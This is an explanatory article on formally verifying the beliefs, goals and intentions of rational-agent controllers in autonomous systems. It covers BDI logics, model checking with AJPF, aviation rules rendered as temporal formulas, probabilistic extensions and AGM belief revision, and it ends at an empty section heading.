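# Verifying the changing beliefs, assumptions, intentions and goals of rational agents

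## What does it mean to verify an agent's beliefs and intentions?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that decides for itself what to do and when. Driverless cars, unmanned aircraft, satellites that hold their own orbit and rovers that inspect nuclear stores are all autonomous to some degree. Engineers give these systems autonomy mostly because the work is too distant, dangerous, repetitive or fast for a human operator. Verification means finding out whether a system meets a set of requirements. Formal verification does this with logic and mathematics, and usually covers every possible behaviour of the system, whereas testing covers only a sample.

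Most software requirements concern what the program does and when. A lift controller, for instance, must keep the doors shut while the lift is moving. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) argued in *Verifying Autonomous Systems* that software which makes its own decisions raises the further question of why it chooses one course of action over another. This matters because two systems can do the same thing for different reasons. A rover that stops because it has detected a person ahead looks the same from outside as one that stops because its route planner has crashed, but only the first is likely to stop for the next person.

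This question applies only to some machines that run unattended. Fisher (2021), in a slide talk also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, distinguishes automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems. An automatic system carries out activities that its designers fixed in advance. An adaptive system, such as a feedback controller, tunes its performance using feedback from its environment. An autonomous system makes decisions based on what it currently believes about its situation. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, draw a similar distinction using an assembly-plant robot. The robot may work independently and even intelligently, but the factory controls its surroundings so tightly that engineers can predict everything it will do, including its decisions. Leahy and colleagues therefore call it automated. They do not use intelligence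 as the test, because even quite a simple system can make its own decisions in a complicated environment.

### Beliefs, goals and intentions

We can only determine why a system made a choice if there is something to inspect. Neural networks, genetic algorithms and complex control systems can all act autonomously, but Fisher, Dennis and Webster point out that these systems' reasons for acting are often opaque. They focus instead on rational agents, which have explicit reasons for their choices and should be able to explain them if necessary. "Rational" is a technical term here and doesn't imply great intelligence.

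An agent's reasons for acting are its beliefs, goals and intentions. A belief is something the agent takes to be true about itself, other agents or its environment, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A goal is a state of affairs the agent wants to bring about. Older papers use the term "desire", and people in the field mean goals when they refer to an agent's motivations. An intention is a goal the agent has committed to and is now acting on, usually with a plan.

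Fisher, Dennis and Webster illustrate beliefs, goals and intentions with an agent that has the goal of eating. One of its rules applies when the agent has that goal, believes it has money, and does not believe it has food. The rule's plan is to adopt the goal of going to the shop, buy food there, adopt the goal of going home, eat, and add the belief that it has eaten. Eating is only a goal until the agent takes up this plan and has steps waiting to be carried out, at which point it becomes an intention. The agent's memory stores its reasons for walking to the shop: it wants to eat, believes it has money, and does not believe it has food.

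A belief in this sense is an entry in a list that the program reads, and an intention is a goal with a stack of pending steps. A verifier can inspect both, so verification doesn't require deciding whether the program has a mind.

The vocabulary does, however, come from the study of human minds. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman set out a theory of practical reasoning in which an intention is more than a strong desire because it commits a person to a course of action and so shapes their later plans. According to *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* (2020), software that follows the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model still largely keeps to Bratman's principles, although he meant them for human psychology. *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2021)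 traces the line from the philosophy to agent designs and then to programming languages. The most influential early language was AgentSpeak, which adapted logic programming, a style in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the machine draws the conclusions. Its descendants include Gwendolen, the language that Fisher, Dennis and Webster used for the agents they verified. A decade after their article, Dennis and Fisher published a textbook on the approach, *Verifiable Autonomous Systems* (2023), with worked cases on satellites, unmanned aircraft and ethical decision-making.

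### A small decision-maker on top

The method depends on a layered architecture, because rules like the one about the shop are not used to fly an aircraft directly. Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe three layers. The bottom layer is the hardware that interacts with the physical world, such as sensors, motors and propulsion. The middle layer is continuous control, such as an autopilot that makes constant small adjustments to hold a course. The top layer is the agent, which makes occasional large decisions. In an unmanned aircraft, the autopilot can fly to a given destination without help, and the agent steps in only if the destination changes or something unexpected happens.

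Each layer suits a different kind of checking. Engineers test the hardware in real environments, and they analyse the control layer mathematically and test it in simulation. Only the agent is checked exhaustively with logic, because the control layer deals with speeds, angles and distances that vary continuously, which makes its possible states effectively endless. The agent rarely bases a choice on an exact sensor reading. It usually acts on a signal from the layer below that some threshold has been crossed. This signal is a percept, information from the sensors that usually becomes a belief. Because each percept is either present or absent, an agent that uses only a handful of them has a state space that a computer can search.

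The search still takes a lot of computation, which is a reason to keep the agent small. In a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems*, Fisher said that high-level rules stay fairly transparent as their numbers grow, but that proof methods do not scale so well and verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible. Fisher had only anecdotal evidence of how common the layered design was in industry. Engineers in aerospace and automotive firms reported more and more systems with a separate "executive" or "control module", whether or not they called it an agent.

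This arrangement can still include machine learning at a lower level. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) give a BDI agent the executive decisions, such as choosing the next waypoint, and use learned components only for narrower jobs, such as classifying images. In their example, a rover patrolling a store of radioactive waste is heading to waypoint B when its sensors report an obstacle, so it turns off to waypoint C. When the operator asks why, the system can answer from its own records that it believed there was an obstacle on the way to B and that it has a rule against collisions.

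In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) describe the choice between explicit logical rules and learned components as a compromise, because the rules are often easier to verify but the learned components typically scale better. They consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

### What changes when the pilot leaves

Before an aircraft may fly, its makers have to convince a regulator that it is safe with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. If a pilot is on board, the argument normally assumes that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, given the right information and working controls. Fisher, Dennis and Webster observe that analysts usually just assume the human is benevolent and then analyze the machinery.

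When an aircraft flies itself, a program makes the choices that used to belong to the pilot. Nobody has grounds to presume that the program's intentions are good, so its choices need evidence of their own. Fisher, Dennis and Webster conclude that the analysis can go further than it did before, because a regulator can inspect a rational agent's intentions and choices but had to take a pilot's on trust.

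A list of known hazards is also not enough to verify an agent in an uncertain environment. Fisher notes that current approaches to certification often assume a finite set of hazards that can all be identified beforehand and do not change over the life of the system. This is reasonable in a predictable environment, where designers can code a response to each hazard. In an uncertain one, they cannot list every decision the system will face, so verification has to cover how the system decides.

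Fisher, Dennis and Webster ask that the agent never choose an option that it believes will lead to something bad. Asking that the system never end up in danger would be too much, because no model of the world is precise enough to predict the result of every action. People apply a similar standard to each other. We generally accept that a driver behaved safely if they took account of the available information and competently made the safest decision it allowed, even if things then went wrong.

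The standard distinguishes knowingly choosing a danger from encountering one unknowingly. Suppose a robot searching a collapsed building leaves an area it believes is empty, but a survivor is lying there under rubble its sensors could not penetrate. The robot made no error by this standard, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had. It would have failed if it had detected the survivor and left anyway. Farrell and colleagues build a similar idea into their definition of active safety, under which a system performs only actions that "do not intentionally lead to an unsafe state".

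The survivor is no better off even if the robot is not at fault, so Fisher, Dennis and Webster divide the old question of whether a system is correct into two: whether the agent makes only correct choices given what it believes about its environment, and how accurate and reliable those beliefs are. Their article deals with the first question. They expect the second to need other and sometimes more complex techniques, because sensing can be continuous and uncertain.

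Checking only an agent's beliefs or only its choices tells us little. An agent that never believed anything was dangerous would pass a check on its choices, because it could never knowingly choose a danger. An agent with accurate beliefs could still rank its options badly and drive at an obstacle it had correctly identified. The accuracy of beliefs seems harder to verify. Leahy and colleagues write that most autonomous systems will have to maintain their own simplified picture of the environment, and that it is unclear how to verify that this picture matches the environment.

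The idea of judging a system against its own knowledge soon spread beyond robotics. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) note that ordinary software runs on a machine whose workings are fixed and known, whereas an AI system works in surroundings that its designers know only partly. Citing a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and three co-authors, they suggest that verifiers could sometimes avoid modelling the real environment by showing only that the system "acts correctly given the knowledge that it has". Richard Mallah repeated the suggestion in the Future of Life Institute's *Landscape of AI Safety and Beneficence Research* (2017), but warned that the approach puts a "much stronger onus" on the formal specification to be valid.

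An example from elsewhere in Russell and colleagues' article shows why the warning matters. A robot vacuum cleaner that can empty its container, and is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, will dump the same dirt and clean it up over and over. Its beliefs are accurate and its choices follow from them, but the requirement is faulty, and no proof about the agent's reasoning would reveal that.

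### Two kinds of assumption

Russell and colleagues give the standard form of a theorem about an agent: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Here φ lists the verifier's assumptions about the environment, not the agent's, though the literature tends to use the word "assumption" for both.

An agent assumption is a claim about the environment that the agent's choices rely on but that the agent does not check. For example, the agent that wants to eat goes to the shop without checking that the shop is open, and after the eating action it records the belief that it has eaten without a percept to confirm this. Unlike a belief, an agent assumption need not be written in the program. The agent can revise its belief that there is no food when a percept reports food, but its assumption that the shop is open is only implicit in the order of the plan's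 steps, so no percept will change it. *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018) defines assumptions mathematically for agents whose plans a computer derives automatically. Here, an assumption specifies the set of strategies that the agent considers possible for its environment, where a strategy is a complete rule for how the environment responds to whatever the agent does. The definition excludes assumptions that no environment could fulfil.

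A verification assumption is a claim about the environment that the verifiers build into a proof about the agent. The assumption may not appear anywhere in the agent itself. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, people verifying a cruise control assume that a driver never brakes and accelerates at the same time, so they don't have to examine those cases.

A second rescue robot, which lifts rubble off survivors, shows the difference between an agent assumption and a verification assumption. A programmer could make it conclude that a trapped person is free as soon as it has moved some rubble, which would rely on the agent assumption that moving rubble frees people. The robot that Fisher, Dennis and Webster describe instead keeps lifting until its sensors report that the area is clear. The verifiers then cannot prove that the robot will eventually believe the person is free, because the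 sensors might never report that the area is clear. They therefore add a verification assumption, related to the one left out of the robot, that whenever the robot intends to free someone, it will eventually believe that the rubble is clear. With this assumption, they can prove that a message reporting a trapped person always eventually leads to the belief that the person is free.

A false agent assumption can make the agent do the wrong thing, as when the cruder robot leaves someone half buried. If a verification assumption is false, the agent still follows its program and may still behave well, but the proof is no longer a reason to think it will.

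### Temporal logic, model checking and runtime monitoring

Ordinary logic deals with what is true, but requirements on an agent also have to cover how things unfold over time. Temporal logic adds operators for this, and the most useful are "always" and "eventually". Engineers use "always" to state that something bad never happens, which is a safety property, and "eventually" to state that something good will happen at some point, which is a liveness property. Verifiers of rational agents add further operators for belief and intention. For example, British air regulations forbid an aircraft to taxi at an aerodrome without permission. Fisher, Dennis and Webster turned this into the requirement that, always, if the agent believes it is taxiing, then it believes that it has clearance. The formula doesn't cover whether the control tower really gave clearance, so the accuracy of that belief has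 to be checked separately.

Model checking tests such a requirement against every possible run of a system. Dennis, in a keynote paper also called *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, explains it with an agent that has just two rules: stop if you believe there is an obstacle, and follow the path if you believe there is one. The requirement is that the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle. The sensors can report an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so the checker examines four cases, and three cause no trouble. When the sensors report both, the outcome depends on which rule has priority, and if the programmer has ranked them wrongly, the agent follows the path into the obstacle. The checker then returns that run as a counterexample. Dennis reports that the method typically finds mistakes of this kind, where several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong. A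 tester who tries each rule separately can easily miss them. The number of runs limits the method, because each additional yes-or-no percept doubles the combinations that can arrive at each step.

Model checking of this sort takes place before the system goes into service. A runtime monitor is a program that watches the system while it runs, compares each event with a specification, and reports any event that the specification does not allow. If the specification describes the verifiers' assumptions, the monitor can report when the real environment departs from them, for instance when a driver does press both pedals. It cannot choose a remedy by itself. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes have weakened. A monitor can detect that the car no longer slows as quickly as it should, but something else has to decide whether to brake earlier, keep to less hazardous conditions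 or stop altogether. Fisher complains that it has become far too popular to build an autonomous system, let it act freely, and rely on a monitor to flag anything bad. A monitor that tracks only outward behaviour cannot show why the system chose that behaviour.

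## How can a requirement on beliefs and intentions be written down?

Before a computer can check the requirement that an aircraft never knowingly fly into danger, someone must decide exactly when a program counts as knowing something. Logicians write B p for "the agent believes p" and I p for "the agent intends p", alongside the temporal operators □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually". The hard part is defining when B p and I p are true, and the logics that grew out of philosophy do this quite differently from the tools that verify real programs.

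### Belief and possible worlds

In most logics of belief, an agent believes p exactly when p is true in every situation, or possible world, that its beliefs leave open. Suppose a rover believes it is in a corridor but has no information about the door at the far end. Its beliefs leave open a world where the door is open and a world where it is shut. The rover is in a corridor in both worlds, so it believes that it is in a corridor. The door is open in only one of them, so the rover believes neither that the door is open nor that it is shut. Not believing p is therefore different from believing that p is false, and one of the aviation rules below depends on this difference.

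Meyer, Broersen and Herzig (2015), in *BDI Logics*, survey the field and give the standard axioms for belief, which go by the name KD45:

- **K:** if the agent believes p and believes that p implies q, it believes q.
- **D:** the agent never believes both p and not-p.
- **4:** if the agent believes p, it believes that it believes p.
- **5:** if the agent does not believe p, it believes that it does not believe p.

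K follows from the definition of belief. D holds as long as at least one world is consistent with the agent's beliefs. Axioms 4 and 5 give the agent introspection, and they hold if the agent has the same beliefs in every world consistent with its beliefs. KD45 has no axiom requiring beliefs to be true, because an agent with a faulty sensor can believe something false.

Desires and intentions are usually given only axioms K and D. For intentions, K means that an agent that intends p and intends that p implies q also intends q, and D means that it never intends both p and not-p. D is a strong condition on desires, because people often want incompatible things. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, justify it by separating goals from desires. Desires may conflict, but goals are mutually consistent desires that the agent has chosen.

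### Two accounts of intention

Bratman's theory of intention came without a formal semantics. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, supplied one by building intention out of belief, preference, time and action. A preference here is a desire that the agent has already filtered through its beliefs about what is possible. In the slightly simplified version that Meyer and colleagues give, the definition has three steps:

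1. An agent has the *achievement goal* p if it prefers that p will eventually be true and believes that p is false now.
2. It has the *persistent goal* p if it has that achievement goal and will keep it until it believes either that p is true or that p will never be true.
3. It *intends* p if it has the persistent goal p and believes that it can bring p about by an action of its own.

The full definition also lets an agent drop a goal for other reasons. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a student who comes home late without a key and plans to climb over the wall. Another student then arrives and opens the door. The first student has not climbed the wall and still could, but no longer has any reason to.

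An intention, on this account, is a goal that the agent will not give up too easily. Singh pointed out in 1992 that this definition has some odd consequences, and Creel, Menzel and Ioerger tried to repair them in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (2007). For example, an agent can never intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because to intend an action it must believe that it has not just done that action. A rescue robot that has just lifted a piece of rubble could not intend to lift another. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to the outcome the agent expects from it. A lumberjack chopping at a tree intends a deeper cut with every stroke, so no two strokes have the same intended outcome.

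Rao and Georgeff treated intention as a basic attitude with its own operator, which is closer to Bratman's view that intentions do not reduce to beliefs and desires. In Cohen and Levesque's logic a possible world is a single line of events, whereas in Rao and Georgeff's it is a tree whose branches are the choices open to the agent. A statement is *optional* if it is true on at least one branch and *inevitable* if it is true on all of them. If the agent is unsure what the world is like, its beliefs allow several trees. Pruning these to the branches the agent wants gives the trees for its goals, and pruning them further to the branches it has committed to gives the trees for its intentions.

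Rao and Georgeff then add axioms to connect the three attitudes. An agent must believe that each of its goals is achievable on some branch, and anything it intends to make possible must also be among its goals. If it intends something, it believes that it intends it. If it intends to perform a basic action now, it attempts the action, though the attempt may fail. Meyer and colleagues find this last axiom rather strict, since an agent might sensibly delay the action. Rao and Georgeff also give rules for when an agent should drop an intention.

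### The side-effect problem

A standard test for a logic of intention is the example of a visit to the dentist. The patient intends to have a tooth filled and believes that the filling will hurt, but does not intend the pain. If the filling did not hurt, the patient would not seek pain in some other way. A logic fails the test if it implies that agents intend everything they believe will follow from what they intend.

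Cohen and Levesque claim in their abstract that agents need not intend every side effect they foresee. In their logic, though, the worlds an agent prefers must be among those it believes possible. If fillings hurt in every world a dental patient believes possible, they hurt in every world the patient prefers, so a patient who prefers a filling also prefers the pain. The pain still doesn't count as an intention, because intentions must persist, and the patient might later stop believing that fillings hurt and drop the pain as a goal. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only for agents whose beliefs change, so a patient who will always believe that fillings hurt has to intend the pain.

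In Rao and Georgeff's own logic, every world the agent believes possible must have a pruned version among its goal worlds, but the agent may have other goal worlds too. Pain is therefore not a goal if the filling does not hurt in at least one goal world, however firmly the patient expects pain. The patient can still use that belief in planning, for instance by bringing a painkiller. The drawback is that the agent may consider some of its goal worlds impossible, which is an odd way to describe what someone is aiming for. The solution does not depend on branching time, since Rao and Georgeff (1991) also treat the problem in linear time in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*.

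The dentist example shows that "the agent never intends harm" can be a weak requirement. In a logic that passes this test, an agent may foresee harm, accept it and act anyway without intending it. A requirement meant to rule this out has to cover the agent's beliefs about consequences as well as its intentions.

### Logical omniscience

Possible-worlds logics have another defect that is harder to remove, which philosophers call logical omniscience. A theorem of logic is true in every possible world, so an agent believes every theorem. By axiom K, it also believes everything that follows from its other beliefs. An agent that believed the rules of chess would therefore believe the correct answer to whether White can force a win. Goals and intentions are affected too. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, an agent intends all logical truths and whatever follows by logic alone from its other intentions.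 The dentist's patient can intend the filling without intending the pain only because "fillings hurt" is not a theorem.

This is a serious mismatch with real software. Suppose a plant controller believes that a valve is shut and that pressure rises whenever the valve is shut. In the logic, it already believes that pressure is rising. In the program, it believes this only if the programmer wrote a rule that draws the conclusion and the rule has run. We could therefore prove that the ideal agent has this belief even though the real controller does not.

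Rao and Georgeff mention a partial remedy, a weaker semantics that gives up K and the rule that agents believe all theorems, but they preferred to keep the traditional version. Creel and colleagues concede that their repaired theory still has the omniscience problem in full and a trace of the side-effect problem. More recent work on the logic of intention includes *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025). Hyperintensional logics can treat two statements differently even when they are true in exactly the same worlds.

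### A language that a program can answer

The logics of intention were also hard to automate. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, doubt that they suit automatic verification, pointing in particular to the relation between trees and pruned trees in Rao and Georgeff's logic. Li and Smith, in *Refining autonomous agents with declarative beliefs and desires*, object instead that it is usually difficult to tell how the mental states in such formalisms relate to a program's states. Progress on automation has continued with *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025), which extends a branching-time logic with belief, preference and intention, and supplies both a complete set of axioms and a model-checking algorithm.

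The verifiers of rational agents took a more direct route. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use a model checker called AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder), whose property language borrows the operators of BDI logic but defines them by looking inside the program. Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues (2017), in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle*, and *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) both set out its grammar. The main operators are these:

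| Formula | True when |
|---|---|
| B(agent, f) | f follows from the agent's belief base, its stored list of beliefs |
| G(agent, f) | f is among the agent's goals |
| I(agent, f) | f is a goal with a stack of steps attached |
| A(agent, f) | the agent takes action f |
| P(f) | f is true in the environment and available as a percept |

Verifiers can join these with "and", "or" and "not", and with temporal operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". According to *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), the temporal operators apply to runs of the program, which are sequences of program states. A run may go on forever, but it can contain only a finite number of different states.

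This approach lets the computer find an answer for every formula. To decide whether the agent believes f, the checker queries the belief base at that point in the run, without searching through imagined worlds. The approach also avoids treating the agent as omniscient. The plant controller believes that pressure is rising only if the program can derive this from its belief base, so the formula is about beliefs that the software really has.

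The language is also much less expressive than the logics it borrows from. The grammar in *Model Checking AORTA* requires f to be a single concrete fact with no variables, such as "the robot is at door 3", so it cannot express a belief about a belief. This means that axioms 4 and 5 cannot be stated, and neither can "the aircraft believes that the control tower believes it is taxiing". A programmer can store a fact called "tower_believes_taxiing", but the checker treats it as a label with no connection to anything the tower believes.

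It also rules out believing that one of two things is true without believing either in particular. For the robot that searches a collapsed building, Fisher, Dennis and Webster require that whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes it has found someone or it believes the area is empty. They could not have written the weaker condition that the robot believes "found or empty". Axiom D isn't guaranteed either, because a belief base can contain both "door open" and "door shut" unless the programmer prevents it.

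Li and Smith instead treat a belief as a temporal formula about how the environment will behave, so an agent can have beliefs about the future. The agent avoids actions that depend on the environment doing something the agent does not expect, and it updates a belief when an input contradicts it. Engineers refine a design by replacing it with a more detailed version that should behave consistently with the original. The drawback of Li and Smith's method is that the standard proof of a refinement's correctness no longer suffices once beliefs and desires restrict what the agent does, so they have to add further conditions.

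### Never intend what you believe is bad

Fisher, Dennis and Webster's standard, that an agent should never choose an option it believes will lead to something bad, can now be written as a formula. In *Verifying autonomous systems* it takes roughly this form:

B(φ ⇒ ◇bad) ⇒ ¬I φ

Here φ is any state of affairs that the agent might try to bring about, ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not". If the agent believes that achieving φ eventually leads to something bad, it does not intend φ. The formula is a schema, so each choice of φ and of "bad" gives a separate requirement. For example, if φ is "the rover is at waypoint B" and the bad outcome is a collision, the rover must not intend to reach B while it believes that going there ends in a collision.

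The arrow inside the belief has to mean that something bad follows whenever φ comes about in the future. In ordinary logic, "φ implies anything" is true whenever φ is false. With that reading, a rover that believed it was not yet at B would also believe "if I am at B now, there will be a collision". The schema would then forbid every goal that the rover believed it had not yet reached.

The schema also covers harm that the agent foresees but does not aim at, which "never intends harm" permits. This makes it very strict. If pain counts as bad, for example, an agent that obeys the schema never has a tooth filled, and when every option is bad, it may not intend any of them. Fernandes and colleagues verified a simulated driverless taxi for such a case, a collision that the taxi cannot avoid. Their requirement ranks the outcomes instead of forbidding them. The taxi takes a direction that would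 cause only low damage if there is one, and otherwise one that would cause moderate damage, if there is one. Fisher, Dennis and Webster said their most important future task was to verify that an agent never chooses a course it believes is more likely to end badly than its other options.

The schema also cannot be used in AJPF as it stands, because AJPF's B operator accepts only single facts, and "φ eventually leads to something bad" is not one. The programmer has to give the agent a belief such as "unsafe(waypoint_b)" and rules for when to adopt it. The requirement to check is then that whenever the agent believes unsafe(waypoint_b), it does not intend to go to waypoint B. Predicting danger is left entirely to the rules, so if they miss a danger, the agent can drive into it and still satisfy the requirement.

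### Three Rules of the Air

Requirements for real aircraft come from regulations written in English. In *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues translated three of the British Rules of the Air into formulas for an agent that flies an unmanned aircraft. They chose fairly clear rules that didn't depend on specific heights and distances, but each formula still differs from its rule in several ways.

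Under the first rule, if two aircraft are flying straight towards each other and there is a danger of collision, both must turn right. As a formula about beliefs, it becomes:

□(B objectIsApproaching ⇒ B direction(right))

The formula describes what the agent believes about its direction, not where the aircraft actually goes. If the program records its new direction when it sends the command to turn, and the rudder then jams, the formula is true even though the aircraft flies straight on. It is also true if the sensors miss the other aircraft, because the agent then has no belief to act on. The formula omits the rule's condition that there be a "danger of collision", so the agent must turn for anything it believes is approaching. It also covers only one of the two pilots bound by the rule.

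Webster and colleagues also wrote the rule without beliefs, using the program's own variables: always, if an object is approaching, the direction is right. This looks closer to the regulation, but "direction" is still a value in the computer's memory. To test the effect of imperfect sensing, they built a probabilistic model in which the sensor detects an approaching object 95% of the time. In this model, the aircraft followed the rule on only 87% of the paths on which an object approached. The figure is lower than 95% presumably because a flight can include several encounters, and a single miss breaks an "always" rule.

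The second rule is that an aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise:

□((B changeHeading ∧ B nearAerodrome ∧ ¬B toldOtherwise) ⇒ ¬B direction(right))

The symbol ∧ means "and". The rule calls for a left turn, but the formula only requires that the agent not believe it is turning right, so an agent with no belief about its direction would satisfy it. "Told otherwise" covers the traffic pattern, signals on the ground and instructions from a controller. Fisher, Dennis and Webster translate the formula as saying that the agent "believes it has not been told to do otherwise", but the formula contains the weaker condition that the agent does not believe it has been told otherwise. If its radio were dead, a careful agent might have no belief either way, and the formula would still restrict its turns while the English version would not.

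The first two rules can also conflict. If another aircraft approaches head-on while the agent is making a turn near an aerodrome, one formula requires the agent to believe that it is turning right and the other forbids that belief. In the version that uses program variables, Webster and colleagues added an explicit exception to the second rule for approaching objects. The version about beliefs has no such exception, so it avoids the conflict only if the programmer uses "changeHeading" to mean turning as part of normal navigation and the agent drops the "changeHeading" belief when it takes evasive action.

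The third rule is the ban on taxiing without permission, which in symbols is:

□(B taxiing ⇒ B taxiClearanceGiven)

The formula leaves out whether the tower really gave clearance, which part of the aerodrome the clearance covers, and whether it is still valid. An agent that never deletes an old clearance from its belief base would satisfy the formula on every later flight.

Webster and colleagues found that the literal head-on rule was sometimes the wrong requirement. If the other aircraft drops its left wing, it is about to turn left, and a sensible pilot would also turn left because turning right would make a collision much more likely. They gave the agent plans for this and replaced the single formula with three. In the first, if the agent believes that an object is approaching and intends to turn right, the agent believes that it is turning right too. If the object intends to turn left,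 the agent turns left, and if the intention is unknown, the agent follows the written rule. The other aircraft's intention is represented only as a fact in the agent's belief base, so the formulas don't use the I operator. Webster and colleagues argue that this does not really conflict with the Rules of the Air, since all of the rules leave room for a pilot's judgment, though someone had to decide what good judgment was before the checker could test for it.

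### Adding probability and deadlines

None of these formulas contains a number, though engineers often want one. In the 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher gave the example of a robot that has been asked a question. A first requirement might be that the robot replies within 30 seconds with a probability of at least 80%. To cover the robot's reasons as well, the verifiers would require a probability of at least 80% that the robot comes to believe someone has made a request and then intends to reply within 30 seconds.

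The sentence has at least two readings. The robot might have 30 seconds to form an intention to reply, or it might form an intention to reply within 30 seconds. The first reading sets a deadline for the robot's reasoning, but under the second the robot could take an hour to form the intention. Neither reading guarantees a reply. The 80% describes how often things go well, not how confident the robot is. A formal language for such requirements has to distinguish all of these, and Fisher said that few people had yet studied combinations of probability, real time, belief and intention in detail. At the time, his group could verify agents or verify probabilities, but not both together.

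Such combinations are much harder to check automatically than to describe. As early as 1991, Rao and Georgeff's *Deliberation and Its Role in the Formation of Intentions* presented a model that combined beliefs, goals, intentions, time, actions, probabilities and payoffs. But *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* (2015) proves that checking even very simple formulas about one agent's probabilities is undecidable if the agent has perfect recall, meaning that it remembers everything it has observed. No algorithm can give the right answer in every such case, because the agent can assign different probabilities after every different history, and the number of histories is unlimited.

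Huang and colleagues met the same barrier with PRTL (probabilistic rational temporal logic), which comes closest to what Fisher described. PRTL extends a standard logic of probability and time with operators for belief, goal, intention, capability and trust. One agent trusts another to do a task to the degree that it believes the other is able or willing to do it. In one of their examples, Alice has 10 dollars and Bob has 5. If Alice invests her money with Bob, he can turn the 15 dollars into 40 and then either share it equally or keep it all. Whether she should invest depends on what she believes about his goals and intentions, and PRTL represents those beliefs as probabilities. A verifier can write in PRTL that Alice will eventually trust Bob, with at least a given probability, to behave in a way that gets a task done.

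Model checking for PRTL is undecidable in general because beliefs depend on the whole history. Huang and colleagues identify restrictions on the formulas and the systems that make it decidable, and in some cases tractable. The models also move in discrete steps, so a 30-second limit would first have to be converted into a number of steps.

*Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (2026) also combines belief and probability, but the beliefs are those of someone assessing a program. After testing and code review, this person might be 95% confident that each part meets its specification, and the logic gives rules for working out how confident to be in the whole program. This is useful where full verification would take too many resources, but one of the inference rules needs infinitely many premises, which the paper describes as a major drawback.

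Engineers can divide Fisher's requirement into parts and check them with separate tools. An agent model checker can establish that whenever the robot believes someone has made a request, it eventually intends to reply. A probabilistic model of the microphone and speech recogniser can estimate how often a spoken request produces that belief in time. But "eventually" has no deadline, so the engineers also need a bound on how long the agent takes to reason before they can combine the two results and claim an 80% probability within 30 seconds.

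## How should beliefs and intentions change together?

An aircraft agent that never deletes an old taxi clearance can satisfy the taxiing rule at every moment of every later flight, even though it should have dropped that outdated belief between flights. To catch faults like this, a verifier needs a standard for how beliefs and intentions should change. Logicians developed one for beliefs in the 1980s and later extended it to intentions.

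### Revising beliefs

Suppose a rover in a nuclear store believes that the lights are on whenever someone is inside, and that someone is inside. It therefore believes that the lights are on. Its camera then shows that they are off. The rover has to give up either the rule about the lights or the belief that someone is inside, and logic alone doesn't determine which.

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes in 1985, and it is known by their initials as AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, the theory represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which includes everything that follows logically from its members. Expansion (+) adds a sentence to K and removes nothing. Contraction (÷) removes a sentence, along with enough others that the rest no longer imply it. Revision (∗)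 adds a sentence p and removes whatever it must to keep the result consistent. The usual definition first contracts by not-p, to make room, and then expands by p:

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

AGM does not tell the rover which belief to give up. It lays down postulates, which are conditions that any rational revision should meet. There are six basic ones:

- **Closure:** the revised set includes all of its own logical consequences.
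- **Success:** the revised set includes the new information.
- **Inclusion:** the revised set includes nothing that doesn't follow from the old beliefs and the new information together.
- **Vacuity:** if the new information is compatible with the old beliefs, the agent adds it and gives up nothing.
- **Consistency:** the revised set is consistent unless the new information contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality:** logically equivalent pieces of information have the same effect.

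Two supplementary postulates concern information that comes in parts. Together they imply that if q is compatible with the beliefs that result from revising by p, then revising by "p and q" gives the same beliefs as revising by p and then adding q.

An agent that obeys all eight postulates behaves as if it had ranked the possible worlds by plausibility, with the worlds that fit its current beliefs at the top. When it learns p, it believes whatever is true in all of the most plausible worlds where p is true. The rover's conclusion therefore depends on its ranking. Gärdenfors proposed that agents should generally give up single facts before laws, because laws explain more. A rover that followed this advice would keep its rule about the lights and conclude that the store is empty. The postulates also allow a ranking that leads the rover to suspect a blown bulb, which a safety engineer might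 prefer because wrongly believing that the store is empty is the more dangerous mistake.

The AGM postulates also allow some very poor reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an agent that satisfies them even though it discards all its old beliefs whenever new information contradicts one. For example, a rover that believed the lights were on could forget its entire map when it found them off. Later theorists added conditions that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information.

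Success is the most controversial of the basic postulates. For a robot, it means believing every percept, even a thermometer reading of −400 °C, which is below absolute zero. Some alternatives to AGM therefore let the agent reject information. In credibility-limited revision, for example, the agent revises its beliefs only if the input belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise keeps them unchanged. Whoever specifies the agent must then decide which information it may reject.

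### Has the world changed?

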